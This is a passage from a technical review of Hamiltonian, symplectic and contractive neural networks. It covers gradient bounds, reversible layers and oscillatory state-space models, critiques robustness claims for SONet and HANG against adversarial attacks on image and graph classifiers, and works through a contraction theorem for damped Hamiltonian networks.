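The bound carries over to the layered network. The derivative of each semi-implicit Euler layer is symplectic, and a product of symplectic matrices is also symplectic, because (M₁M₂)ᵀJ(M₁M₂) = M₂ᵀJM₂ = J. The derivative of a forward Euler layer is generally not symplectic, so the theorem does not apply to networks with forward Euler layers.

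A shorter argument gives the same lower bound under weaker assumptions. The trace of JS is zero whenever J is antisymmetric and S is symmetric, so the flow preserves volume and Φ has determinant 1. At least one eigenvalue of Φ then has absolute value 1 or more, so ‖Φ‖ ≥ 1 in every submultiplicative norm (one with ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖). The argument also allows J to vary with depth, so it covers antisymmetric networks whose weights differ between layers. It also closes a small gap in the proof by Galimberti and colleagues. They state their theorem for every submultiplicative norm, but their last step needs M and Mᵀ to have equal norms, which holds for the Euclidean norm but not, for instance, for the largest row sum.

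Neither argument rules out vanishing for every gradient, because the norm of M measures only its effect on the direction it stretches most, and the gradient of the loss may point elsewhere. Symplecticity also limits how much M can shrink a vector, with a bound that volume preservation alone does not give. With the standard J, the inverse of M is J⁻¹MᵀJ, which has the same norm as M. M can therefore shrink a vector by at most a factor of ‖M‖, so a gradient can vanish along one direction only if the network greatly amplifies another. Such amplification does occur in a two-dimensional network that Galimberti and colleagues construct, whose gradients explode. They also derive an upper bound that rises exponentially with depth.

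### Classification experiments

In 2021 Galimberti and colleagues tested two versions of their network, one with semi-implicit Euler layers and one with forward Euler layers. On small problems in the plane, they compared their network with a multilayer perceptron, which has layers y_{j+1} = σ(K_j y_j + b_j) and no residual connections. In one of these problems, double moons, the task is to find the boundary between two interlocking crescents.

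| Data | Network | Layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double moons | Hamiltonian, semi-implicit Euler | 32 | 100% |
| Double moons | Multilayer perceptron | 8 | 99.7% |
| Double moons | Multilayer perceptron | 32 | 50% |
| MNIST | Convolution and read-out only | 0 | 92.64% |
| MNIST | Haber and Ruthotto's Hamiltonian-inspired layers | 8 | 98.26% |
| MNIST | Hamiltonian, forward Euler | 8 | 98.38% |
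| CIFAR-10 | Hamiltonian, forward Euler | 20 | 92.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 8 | 91.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 56 | 93.68% |

The first three rows test the theorem. Over 960 training iterations, the norm of the Hamiltonian network's sensitivity matrices stayed between 1 and 11. Because this network used the standard J, no gradient on the measured trajectories can have shrunk by more than a factor of 11 while passing back through 32 layers. In the 32-layer perceptron, most of the matrices were close to zero after 400 iterations, and training had stalled at chance level, about 50% accuracy.

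A plain perceptron of that depth is a weak baseline, though. In the toy experiment by Ehrhardt and colleagues, which uses two classes arranged in intertwined spirals (the Swiss roll), a 12-layer Hamiltonian network also reached 100%, the same as the residual network. Residual connections already keep gradients from vanishing when the initial weights are suitable, but without a proof. The image results in the table do not test the theorem, because those networks use forward Euler, but they show that the Hamiltonian form loses little accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the Hamiltonian network had 0.97 million parameters, against 57 million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It scored 1.4 points below ResNet-56, a residual network with 0.85 million parameters.

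More freedom in the weights helps when there are few layers. With four layers on Swiss roll, the forward Euler version reached 93.6%, while three older designs, antisymmetric or Hamiltonian-inspired, reached 77.1% to 90.1%. But the forward Euler version had 20 parameters per layer and the older designs had 8 to 12, and Galimberti and colleagues report that networks with equal numbers of parameters perform alike. The choice of J also matters. When Galimberti and colleagues replaced the standard J in their first paper with one that couples every pair of components, accuracy with four layers rose to 98.9%.

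Since the lower bound holds for any K, designers can also set entries of K to zero and keep the bound. Galimberti and colleagues used this to spread a network over eight computing nodes, each exchanging data only with nearby nodes. With four layers, the distributed network still classified Swiss roll perfectly, using 112 parameters per layer instead of 272. With two layers, its accuracy was 91.05%, compared with 99.90% for the full network.

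### Networks that learn a physical energy

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced a different design in 2019 that is also called a "Hamiltonian neural network". Their network learns the energy function of a mechanical system from observations of its motion, and a solver then predicts how the system will move. Its H approximates a measurable quantity, and t is physical time. In the classifiers, t is depth, and H is used to derive a useful layer and has no meaning outside the network. Galimberti and colleagues call the two kinds of network fundamentally different.

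Symplectic networks, or SympNets, learn a system's motion directly, without modeling its energy. They are trained on pairs of states of the system a fixed time apart. Every layer is a simple symplectic map, so the whole network is symplectic whatever its weights. Tapley proves that, with enough layers of a sufficiently rich type, such networks can approximate the motion of any Hamiltonian system with a smooth energy function as closely as desired on a bounded region.

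The type of layer greatly affects how well a SympNet trains in practice. Many SympNets alternate between layers that change only p and layers that change only q. Tapley trained such a network on data from the energy ½(p² + 2pq + 3q²), whose middle term mixes p and q. Its mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷ after 50,000 passes through the data, while a network whose layers use p and q together reached 10⁻¹⁶ after about 400. Researchers are still working on energies that do not split into a part for p and a part for q, most recently in *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026). According to *Learning Hamiltonian Systems with Pseudo-symplectic Neural Network* (2025), existing designs often need implicit equations, repeated prediction steps or extra dimensions to be exactly symplectic.

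*Symplectic convolutional neural networks* (Yıldız, Janik and Benner, 2025) extended the idea to the convolutional layers used in image processing. Its autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and reconstructs it, outperformed a linear symplectic autoencoder on the wave equation, the nonlinear Schrödinger equation and the sine-Gordon equation.

When the data come from a physical system with symplectic dynamics, a symplectic network does not have to learn that property. A classifier has no such property to exploit. Tapley cites a 2023 proof by Zakwan and colleagues that Hamiltonian deep networks can approximate arbitrary maps, so requiring layers to be volume-preserving and invertible does not in principle exclude any function a classifier needs.

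### Reversible layers and their memory saving

A semi-implicit Euler layer is easy to run backwards. Given p_{j+1} and q_{j+1}, the second equation of the layer yields

q_j = q_{j+1} − h K_pᵀ σ(K_p p_{j+1} + b_p),

and the first then yields p_j from q_j. Neither step inverts a weight matrix or an activation function. This matters for training, because computing the gradients requires the state at every layer. An ordinary network stores all of these states, so its memory use increases with depth. A reversible network stores only the last one and reconstructs the others on the way back.

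*Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (Gal, Eliasof and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. The models recompute intermediate states instead of storing them all, so the memory needed for these states no longer depends on the number of layers, but computation typically increases by 30 to 50%. The freed memory allows larger batches of training data, which can offset the extra computation. Gal and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than that of standard models, and also convert existing models to reversible form by fine-tuning.

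One of Gal and colleagues' layers copies the Hamiltonian pattern. It splits the state into two halves, updates the first with an attention module that reads the second, and then updates the second with a small perceptron that reads the first. They describe this layer as conserving a discrete form of energy, but it need not conserve any energy. An update of one half by a function of the other is symplectic only if that function has a symmetric Jacobian. Kᵀσ(Kq + b) has one, but attention modules and perceptrons generally do not. The layer is still reversible and volume-preserving, so the norm of its sensitivity matrix is at least 1.

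Gal and colleagues concentrate on the midpoint layer, which computes the next state from the last two:

y_{j+1} = y_{j−1} + 2h f(y_j).

They warn that reversible networks are typically only marginally stable, which can make training difficult. For f(y) = λy, they show that signals keep their size in both directions only if λ is imaginary. Even damping therefore introduces a growing error. With hλ = −0.1, the growth factor r satisfies r² + 0.2r − 1 = 0, which has solutions 0.905 and −1.105. The solution 0.905 matches the decay in the differential equation, while −1.105 corresponds to an error that changes sign and grows by 10.5% at each layer. They also propose a leapfrog layer, which is modelled on a wave equation and needs λ to be real and negative. The design of a language model's blocks doesn't guarantee either condition.

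How accurately a network can be reversed also depends on how much its forward pass shrinks the differences between states. If the forward pass shrinks them by a factor of e¹⁰, running the network backwards amplifies rounding errors about 22,000 times. In a symplectic network with the standard J, the maximum factor by which errors can grow is the same in both directions.

### Conserving and forgetting in sequence models

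Symplectic layers are also used in state-space models, which process long sequences. *Oscillatory State-Space Models* (Rusch and Rus, 2024) builds one such model, LinOSS, from many independent springs pushed by the input sequence, and discretizes it in two ways. The semi-implicit version uses the matrix of the spring above, with a separate stiffness for each spring, so it preserves volume and is reversible. The fully implicit version loses energy. For a spring of stiffness a and step size h, each step multiplies the length of an eigenvector by 1/√(1 + h²a). After 1,000 steps with a = 1 and h = 0.1, only 0.7% of the original length is left.

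Conserving energy is not always an advantage on long sequences. Rusch and Rus found that the first version, which conserves energy, and the implicit version, which loses it, each have strengths that depend on the data. In the implicit version, a and h fix both the frequency of a spring and its loss of energy, so the model cannot learn to forget quickly while oscillating slowly. Boyer, Rusch and Rus (2025) consider forgetting crucial for long-range reasoning. In *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models*, they gave the springs damping that the model learns separately. The damped model consistently outperformed both earlier versions on long-range tasks and halved the number of settings that a user has to search.

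## The view that conservation also defends against adversarial attack

The networks described so far use antisymmetry or a conserved energy to carry signals through many layers. Two groups have argued that the same structure also protects a classifier against adversarial examples. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, proposed an antisymmetric image classifier with a stability theorem, but then traced most of its apparent robustness to the numerical solver. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, argued that Lyapunov stability is the wrong goal for graph networks and that conserving energy works better.

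### SONet and its stability theorem

The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. According to Huang and colleagues, this typically costs more than 10% of accuracy on clean images. They wanted a network that would be robust after ordinary training. Their design, SONet, consists of blocks with two coupled states x and z:

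dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx),
dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz).

The input sets x(0), and the block outputs z at the end of the integration. In image layers, W is a convolution and Wᵀ is the transposed convolution with the same kernel, so a block needs half the parameters of a residual block. Stacking x and z into one vector y gives dy/dt = σ((A − γI)y), which is Haber and Ruthotto's damped layer with a particular antisymmetric matrix A.

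The theorem assumes that σ is strictly increasing and that γ is small but positive. It states that for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that two inputs less than ε apart give outputs less than δ apart, however long the block runs. Huang and colleagues motivate it with the linear case, in which A only rotates the state. With σ included, they apply the similarity argument for DA to the damped Jacobian D(A − γI) and find that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. They conclude from this that the length of y never increases. If so, neither half of the state could become longer than √2 times the input, since the feature layers start with z(0) = x(0).

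### A state whose length grows

The step from eigenvalues to length is wrong, and the smallest possible block shows it. Let x and z be single numbers, and set W = 1, σ = tanh and γ = 0. With y₁ = x and y₂ = z,

dy₁/dt = −tanh y₂, dy₂/dt = tanh y₁.

The orbits are closed curves along which log cosh y₁ + log cosh y₂ is constant. They are not circles, even though the Jacobian has imaginary eigenvalues at every state. The orbit through (3, 0) crosses the diagonal y₁ = y₂ = a where cosh²a = cosh 3 ≈ 10.07, so a ≈ 1.82. The state's distance from the origin is 3 at (3, 0) and 2.58 at (1.82, 1.82), and it rises and falls between these values as the state goes around the orbit.

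SONet's feature layers also start on the diagonal, because they set z(0) = x(0). A block with input 1.82 reaches (0, 3) after about 1.85 units of time. By then the state is 16% longer than at the start, and z is 1.65 times the input, above the proof's limit of √2 ≈ 1.41.

The theorem requires γ > 0, but a little damping does not make the proof valid. Over a fixed time the solution depends continuously on γ, so a state whose length grows from 2.58 to 3 without damping still ends with a length close to 3 if γ is small enough. At the point (1, 3), the length grows at a rate of 0.41 without damping and 0.26 with γ = 0.1. Farther from the origin, the length can grow even with stronger damping. At (10, 12) with γ = 0.5, both components of (A − γI)y lie where tanh is flat, so the velocity is almost exactly (−1, 1), as it would be without damping, and the length grows. In this example such points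 exist for every γ below 1.

The theorem's conclusion can be partly rescued by a different argument. Let u = (A − γI)y, and let V be the sum of s(u_i), where s is the integral of σ, as in the Hamiltonian networks. Then

dV/dt = σ(u)ᵀ(A − γI)σ(u) = −γ‖σ(u)‖²,

because the antisymmetric part cancels. For tanh with constant weights and no bias, every state therefore converges to the origin. Two solutions that start close enough together stay close until both are near the origin, and they stay close after that. So a suitable ε exists for each input and each δ. It may be far smaller than δ, however, so this yields no certificate, just as with Chang and colleagues' definition of stability.

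Without damping, even this weaker statement fails. The orbit through (3, 0) takes about 14.8 units of time, while very small orbits take 2π, or about 6.3. Two states on neighbouring orbits slowly get out of step until they are on opposite sides of the origin, however close together they started. Huang and colleagues used γ = 0 as the default in their experiments, so their theorem does not cover the networks they attacked.

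### Attacks on SONet

The attacks used CIFAR-10 images and were mostly white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network and its weights. The main one was projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and then limits the total change in each pixel value to 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

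Huang and colleagues tested the full SONet and a hybrid that replaces only the first layer of an ordinary ten-layer residual network with an antisymmetric block. For comparison, they trained the same residual network with TRADES, a leading method of adversarial training. The table lists their wider networks and, for TRADES, the setting that puts more weight on robustness.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
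|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Hybrid, first layer replaced | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under 20 steps of PGD, the hybrid was 17 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network, and it was 15 points more accurate on clean images. That would have been a remarkable result for ordinary training, but it was already hard to reconcile with the theorem, which does not cover how much the hybrid's remaining layers amplify a perturbation. The hybrid nevertheless did better than the full SONet, and by 31 points when PGD ran for 1,000 steps.

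The other two attacks removed most of the apparent robustness. The CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack replaces the usual training loss with a loss whose gradients are harder to disturb, based on the gap between class scores. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a direction of attack from the network's outputs for randomly altered copies of the image, so it does not need the network's gradients. CW reduced the hybrid's accuracy to 0%, and SPSA to 11.68%.

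SPSA does not use gradients, so it should normally be a weaker attack than PGD, which does. It was much weaker on the TRADES network but much stronger on both antisymmetric networks, so PGD must have been following misleading gradients on those two. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, in which the network remains easy to fool but its gradients no longer point towards the images that fool it.

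### How the solver masked the gradients

Huang and colleagues traced the masking to adaptive solvers. Their default solver, Dopri5, computes two estimates of different accuracy at each step and uses the difference between them as the error when choosing the next step size. The step sizes therefore change as an attacker alters the image. In an attack on a plain neural ODE with an error tolerance of 0.1, the solver's first step ended at t = 0.262 after one PGD iteration and at 0.244 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, the endpoint moved only from 0.097 to 0.094. Huang and colleagues argue that these shifts disturb the gradients enough to misdirect PGD.

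To test this, they trained networks with different solvers. For the hybrid, they used a larger residual network, WRN-34-10, and again replaced only the first layer.

| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Euler, fixed steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid | Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
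| Hybrid | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Without antisymmetry | Euler, fixed steps | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Without antisymmetry | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |

Accuracy fell to 0% for every network with a fixed step size, while every network with an adaptive solver kept some accuracy, whether or not its weights were antisymmetric. With Dopri5, a larger tolerance also went with higher accuracy under PGD, as the explanation predicts. The pattern was less regular with Bosh3, another adaptive solver. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 66.00%, 67.06% and 65.03% at tolerances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

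The fixed-step rows are weaker evidence against antisymmetry itself than the CW and SPSA results. The fixed step size was 1, and the solver times that Huang and colleagues list run from 0 to 1, so a single step probably covered the whole block. An Euler step that large lengthens the state considerably instead of rotating it, so the Euler network was not conservative. The CW and SPSA results come from networks solved with Dopri5, which follows the differential equation more closely.

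### HANG's case against Lyapunov stability

An attacker of a graph network can add or remove edges or insert new nodes, as well as change the features of a node, such as the words recorded for a paper in a citation network. The edges are part of the differential equation, so such an attack changes f as well as y(0). Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish Lyapunov stability from structural stability, which means that small changes to f leave the qualitative behaviour of the solutions unchanged.

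They argue that a graph network can have both and still be easy to fool. Their main example is GRAND, a network modelled on heat diffusion:

dX/dt = (A_G − αI)X,

where the rows of X are the node states and A_G averages over neighbouring nodes. For α > 1 they prove, under conditions on A_G, that all nodes converge to a single equilibrium. Altering some edges leaves that equilibrium in place. But nodes of different classes end up ever closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

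The two-dimensional system dy₁/dt = −y₁, dy₂/dt = −5y₂ illustrates this without a graph. Suppose the point (0, 1) belongs to class 1. Its trajectory runs straight down to the origin, while a trajectory from (0.01, 1) bends towards the horizontal axis because its vertical component decays five times as fast as its horizontal one. If the read-out assigns class 1 whenever y₂ > y₁, the second point changes class after about 1.15 units of time, even though the two trajectories keep getting closer. The certified radius shrinks like e^(−4T), because the lead shrinks like e^(−5T) and L shrinks only like e^(−T).

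Zhao and colleagues correctly conclude that Lyapunov stability alone does not make a prediction robust. Their claim that such a misclassification eventually happens with any linear classifier is too strong, because a classifier with its boundary on the horizontal axis keeps both points in class 1 forever. But one classifier that fails is enough to support their conclusion.

### Energy as a defence

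Their alternative, HANG, gives each node a feature vector and a momentum vector. Collected over the whole graph, these are q and p, and they follow Hamilton's equations with the learned energy

H = ‖G₂(tanh(G₁(q, p)))‖.

G₁ and G₂ are graph convolutional layers. The classifier uses only q at the final time. In a variant called HANG-quad, the energy has one term quadratic in p and another, U(q), that depends only on q. By the Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem from mechanics, a strict local minimum of U is a Lyapunov stable equilibrium. HANG-quad builds U from a sine function so that U can have many minima and different classes need not collapse onto one point.

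Zhao and colleagues argue that conserving energy helps resist attacks because the energy H depends on the entire graph, whereas attacks usually target small parts of it, so the system as a whole absorbs the disturbance. They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, for an attacker to redirect the trajectories of particular nodes while conserving energy everywhere. They also infer that each node keeps its own energy and that nodes with different norms stay apart.

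None of this follows from conservation of H. Conservation does not constrain the attacker. The attacked graph starts with a different energy, or with a different function H if its edges have changed, and the equations conserve the new value. A constant total also does not fix each node's share of the energy. For example, two equal pendulums joined by a weak spring pass almost all of their energy back and forth while the total stays the same.

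Conserving the energy H does not keep HANG's state bounded. Zhao and colleagues argue that an unbounded state would make H unbounded, but for given weights the tanh inside H keeps H below a fixed limit however large q and p become. Their summary of stability properties lists bounded output as a property HANG lacks, which contradicts this argument.

### Attacks on HANG

The case for HANG therefore rests on its experiments. Most of them used injection attacks, in which the attacker adds nodes to the graph after training and chooses their features and edges. The attacker could add up to 60 nodes to Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, and up to 200 to Pubmed, which has 19,717 papers in three classes. In the main tests, which were black-box, Zhao and colleagues computed each attack on a surrogate network and then applied the altered graph to the network under test.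 They also ran white-box attacks with full access to the network under test. The table gives results for a version of PGD that places new nodes at random and optimizes their features. GCN is a standard graph convolutional network without a defence.

| Dataset and attack | HANG | HANG-quad | GRAND | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, clean | 87.13% | 79.68% | 87.53% | 88.31% |
| Cora, PGD, black-box | 78.37% | 79.05% | 39.65% | 35.83% |
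| Cora, PGD, white-box | 67.69% | 78.04% | 36.02% | 35.83% |
| Pubmed, clean | 89.93% | 88.10% | 88.44% | 88.46% |
| Pubmed, PGD, black-box | 81.81% | 87.69% | 44.61% | 39.03% |
| Pubmed, PGD, white-box | 68.62% | 87.64% | 39.52% | 39.03% |

The differences are large and recur with two other injection methods and on other datasets. On Coauthor CS, a network of computer science co-authors, HANG had 94.80% accuracy under black-box PGD, while the GCN's accuracy fell to 11.02%. SONet's form of gradient masking cannot explain these results, because the main experiments used Euler's method with a fixed step size.

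The GCN's accuracy is identical in the black-box and white-box tests, which suggests that the surrogate was a GCN. If so, the black-box attacks were optimized against the undefended baseline. Attacking HANG directly lowered its accuracy by another 11 points on Cora and 13 on Pubmed. Adversarial training raised HANG's accuracy under white-box PGD on Pubmed from 68.62% to 88.86%, so the conservative structure alone had left considerable room for improvement.

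HANG-quad lost almost no accuracy in the white-box tests, but larger black-box attacks sharply reduced it. With 200 nodes added to Cora, PGD reduced HANG-quad's accuracy to 29.58% and HANG's to 66.01%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that combining Lyapunov stability with a conserved energy improves robustness only against small changes to the graph.

The larger attacks also show that accuracy in such tests can be far above the worst case. MetaGIA, which updates edges and features in turn, reduced HANG-quad's accuracy to 18.21% with a budget of 120 nodes and 80 edges, but only to 59.47% with 140 nodes and 100 edges. An attacker with the larger budget can leave part of it unused, so the worst-case accuracy there is at most 18.21%, which is at least 41 points below the measured accuracy.

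The evidence for energy conservation is weaker under poisoning attacks, which alter the graph before training. Zhao and colleagues tested Polblogs, a network of links between political blogs, using graphs altered by Metattack, which changes edges to lower accuracy across the whole graph. HANG was less accurate than GRAND at every attack strength from 10% to 25% of the edges, and at 25% it scored 65.80% against GRAND's 67.65%. HANG-quad reached 86.89%. On the same dataset and attack, the network in *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (Eliasof, Murari and colleagues, 2023), which is based on contraction and also updates the graph's edges, reached 87.37%. HANG-quad's accuracy varied by almost 9 points between runs, so the two results are practically equal, and conservation is evidently not necessary for this level of accuracy.

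It is uncertain whether conservation contributes to the robustness at all. The main experiments integrated to T = 3 with Euler steps of size 1, which do not conserve H. Zhao and colleagues compared solvers on the Citeseer citation network, where HANG's accuracy under black-box PGD was 72.31% with forward Euler, 71.85% with fourth-order Runge–Kutta and 70.57% with symplectic Euler. If accurate conservation were the source of the robustness, forward Euler should have done worse. The robustness may come from another feature of the architecture, such as the added momentum or the way the network computes its updates from the gradient of a single function.

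### Adaptive attacks

An attack that ignores how a defence works is not a strong test of it, even with full access to the network. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences for graph networks and found that almost none had been tested against one. They then built adaptive attacks against seven popular defences. All seven were less robust than originally reported, and most were hardly better than an undefended GCN.

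One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the graph's adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that filters out many of the edges an attacker adds. Standard attacks use up their allowed changes on edges that the filter removes, and the approximation makes the gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues searched for an attack using a simpler function with usable gradients in place of the approximation, then tested the attack on the unmodified defence. The defence's accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

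Mujkanovic and colleagues selected the seven defences before HANG was published, so it was not among them. Zhao and colleagues' white-box attacks used HANG's own weights, but the algorithms were standard ones not adapted to a Hamiltonian flow. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend trying attacks that need no gradients, replacing components that distort gradients, and using a loss based on the gap between class scores. All three checks would apply directly to HANG. The SONet results show how much gradient-free attacks and the choice of loss can matter.

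Mujkanovic and colleagues also released the altered graphs from their attacks as a preliminary test for new defences. Eliasof and colleagues used them to test their contraction-based network, and they include HANG among the baselines in their wider comparisons. The test can expose a weak defence, but a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it, because the graphs were altered to attack other networks. More recent work still finds this problem widespread. *GPromptShield* (2026) attributes it to defences that rely on one property to separate added edges from genuine ones, because an attacker can choose edges that preserve that property. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) compares six attacks on four defended networks, including RobustGCN and GCORN.

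An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. The strongest white-box attack that Zhao and colleagues report on Cora, an injection method called TDGIA, left HANG with 64.54% accuracy, so its accuracy against the best possible attack of that size can be no higher. A lower bound above zero would require a certificate, which the experiment doesn't provide. Surviving an attack still has some practical value because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues note, a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data.

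## The view that perturbations must shrink

A certificate requires an upper bound on L, the Lipschitz constant of the flow map, and contraction provides one. If all trajectories approach each other exponentially fast, the effect of a change in the input shrinks as the flow continues. In 2022 Zakwan and colleagues proposed contraction as the basis for a robust neural ODE. Earlier defences built on Lyapunov stable equilibria had shown promising results against attacks, but Zakwan and colleagues note that they do not guarantee robustness by design. Their network keeps the Hamiltonian form and adds damping. Damping alone does not ensure contraction, because a network can lose energy while its trajectories move apart.

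### Energy loss without contraction

The damped form of Hamilton's equations is

dy/dt = (J − R)∇H(y),

where J is antisymmetric and the damping matrix R is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. With external inputs added, this is a port-Hamiltonian system. The term with J cancels from the energy balance as before, which leaves

dH/dt = −∇Hᵀ R ∇H ≤ 0.

The simplest choice is R = γI. It subtracts γ∇H from the velocity, so the state also slides downhill on the energy surface.

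A ball that rolls with friction in a landscape with two valleys shows why falling energy is not contraction. Let its energy be

H = p²/2 + (q² − 1)²/4.

The valleys lie at q = 1 and q = −1, and the hill between them peaks at q = 0 with a height of ¼. One ball starts at rest at q = 0.01 and another at q = −0.01. Each starts with slightly less energy than ¼ and can only lose energy, so neither can cross q = 0. The first settles at q = 1 and the second at q = −1. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 2, a factor of 100, and starting points closer to the hilltop give even larger factors.

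The hilltop, p = q = 0, is a saddle of H, because the energy rises in the direction of p and falls in the direction of q. In two dimensions, no value of γ makes the network contract at a saddle. To prove this, note that the Jacobian of (J − γI)∇H is (J − γI)∇²H, where ∇²H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of H. If J has rows (0, −j) and (j, 0), then

det(J − γI) = γ² + j² > 0.

At a saddle the Hessian has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so its determinant is negative, and so is the Jacobian's. The Jacobian's two eigenvalues therefore have a negative product. A complex conjugate pair would have a positive product, so the eigenvalues are real and one of them, λ, is positive. A small perturbation along its eigenvector grows like e^(λt).

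Measuring distances in another norm does not help, because for any norm, a matrix's logarithmic norm is never smaller than the largest real part of its eigenvalues (Kuang and Lin, 2026, *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*).

In the double well with j = 1, λ equals √(1 + γ²), so stronger damping speeds up the separation. The extra term −γ∇H moves the state downhill, which at a saddle means away from the ridge on either side. Mechanical friction acts only on the momentum, and it slows the separation but cannot stop it. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, λ is still 0.95.

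In higher dimensions the determinant can be positive at a saddle, but an energy argument still works. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues, 2026) applies it to equilibria that are not minima of H. Every neighbourhood of such an equilibrium contains states with less energy than the equilibrium. Since energy never rises, a trajectory from one of these states cannot converge to the equilibrium, as contraction would require. The paper also shows that its energies, which have several separate minima and rise to infinity in every direction, must have at least one further equilibrium of this kind. A damped network of this type with two separate minima therefore cannot contract. The many minima of HANG-quad, which are meant to keep classes apart, would also prevent contraction if one added damping.

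The energy of the Hamiltonian classifiers has no saddles, because its Hessian KᵀDK has no negative eigenvalues, but some eigenvalues can be zero or nearly zero. If K is not invertible, the energy does not curve along some directions. With tanh, the slopes in D also approach zero far from the origin. At z = 10 the slope is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the forces on two states in that region are almost the same and the gap between them hardly changes. Contraction at a fixed rate requires strong convexity, which means that the energy's curvature stays above a positive constant in every direction. Zakwan and colleagues obtain this by adding ½κ‖y‖² to H, with κ > 0, which adds κI to the Hessian and κy to the gradient.

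### The contractive Hamiltonian theorem

Their full equation is

dy/dt = (J − γI)(Kᵀσ(Ky + b) + (WᵀW + κI)y).

K, b and a second matrix W are trainable and may change with depth, while J is a fixed antisymmetric matrix. The theorem needs bounds on the curvature of the energy. If the slopes of σ lie between 0 and m (for tanh, m = 1), then all eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between

c₁ = min λ_min(WᵀW) + κ and
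c₂ = max [λ_max(WᵀW) + m λ_max(KᵀK)] + κ,

where the minimum and maximum run over all depths, and λ_min and λ_max stand for the smallest and largest eigenvalue of a matrix. From these two numbers come the mean curvature β = (c₁ + c₂)/2 and the relative spread

α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁),

which is 0 if the energy is a perfectly round bowl and close to 1 if it is much steeper in some places or directions than in others. Let j be the norm of J, which is 1 for the standard J. The theorem states that the network contracts if there is an ε > 0 with α² + ε < 1 and

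γ ≥ j √((α² + ε) / (1 − α² − ε)).

The spread matters because J rotates a gap without changing its length only if the bowl is round. In an elongated bowl, J moves states along ellipses, which lengthens some gaps for part of the way, and the damping has to offset this lengthening.

The proof follows the gap δ between two trajectories. The difference between their energy gradients is δ multiplied by an average of the Hessian along the line between them, and this average also has its eigenvalues between c₁ and c₂. Write it as βI + X. The norm of X is then at most αβ. With F = J − γI,

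d‖δ‖²/dt = 2δᵀF(βI + X)δ = −2βγ‖δ‖² + 2δᵀFXδ.

J has dropped out of the first term because δᵀJδ = 0, but it remains in the second. To bound the second term, use the inequality 2uᵀv ≤ νβ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/(νβ), which holds for every ν > 0, with u = Fᵀδ and v = Xδ. Since FFᵀ = JJᵀ + γ²I, the squared length of u is at most (γ² + j²)‖δ‖², and so

d‖δ‖²/dt ≤ β[−2γ + ν(γ² + j²) + α²/ν] ‖δ‖².

Setting ν = γ/(γ² + j²) turns the bracket into −γ + α²(γ² + j²)/γ. The condition on γ is equivalent to γ² ≥ (α² + ε)(γ² + j²), so the bracket is at most −ε(γ² + j²)/γ. The result is

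d‖δ‖²/dt ≤ −ρ‖δ‖², with ρ = εβ(γ² + j²)/γ,

and hence ‖δ(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ρt/2)‖δ(0)‖.

Zakwan and colleagues write the same steps as a matrix inequality and take the conclusion from a condition in *On contraction of time-varying port-Hamiltonian systems*, by Barabanov, Ortega and Pyrkin. *Power System Electromagnetic Transient Stability* (2025) counts only two groups of papers devoted to the contraction of port-Hamiltonian systems. One requirement it reports from this literature, a bound on J relative to the damping, has the same form as the condition on γ.

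The first theorem in the 2022 paper gives ε as the contraction rate, which cannot be right in general. If K and W are zero, the equation is dy/dt = κ(J − γI)y, and the distance between two solutions shrinks exactly like e^(−κγt). With the standard J, the theorem allows ε = 0.5 and γ = 1, but for κ = 0.01 the true rate is then only 0.01. The second theorem uses ρ/2, which is valid in this case because it equals 0.005, below the true rate.

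That second theorem bounds the sensitivity matrix between any two depths:

‖Φ(T, T − t)‖ ≤ e^(−ρt/2).

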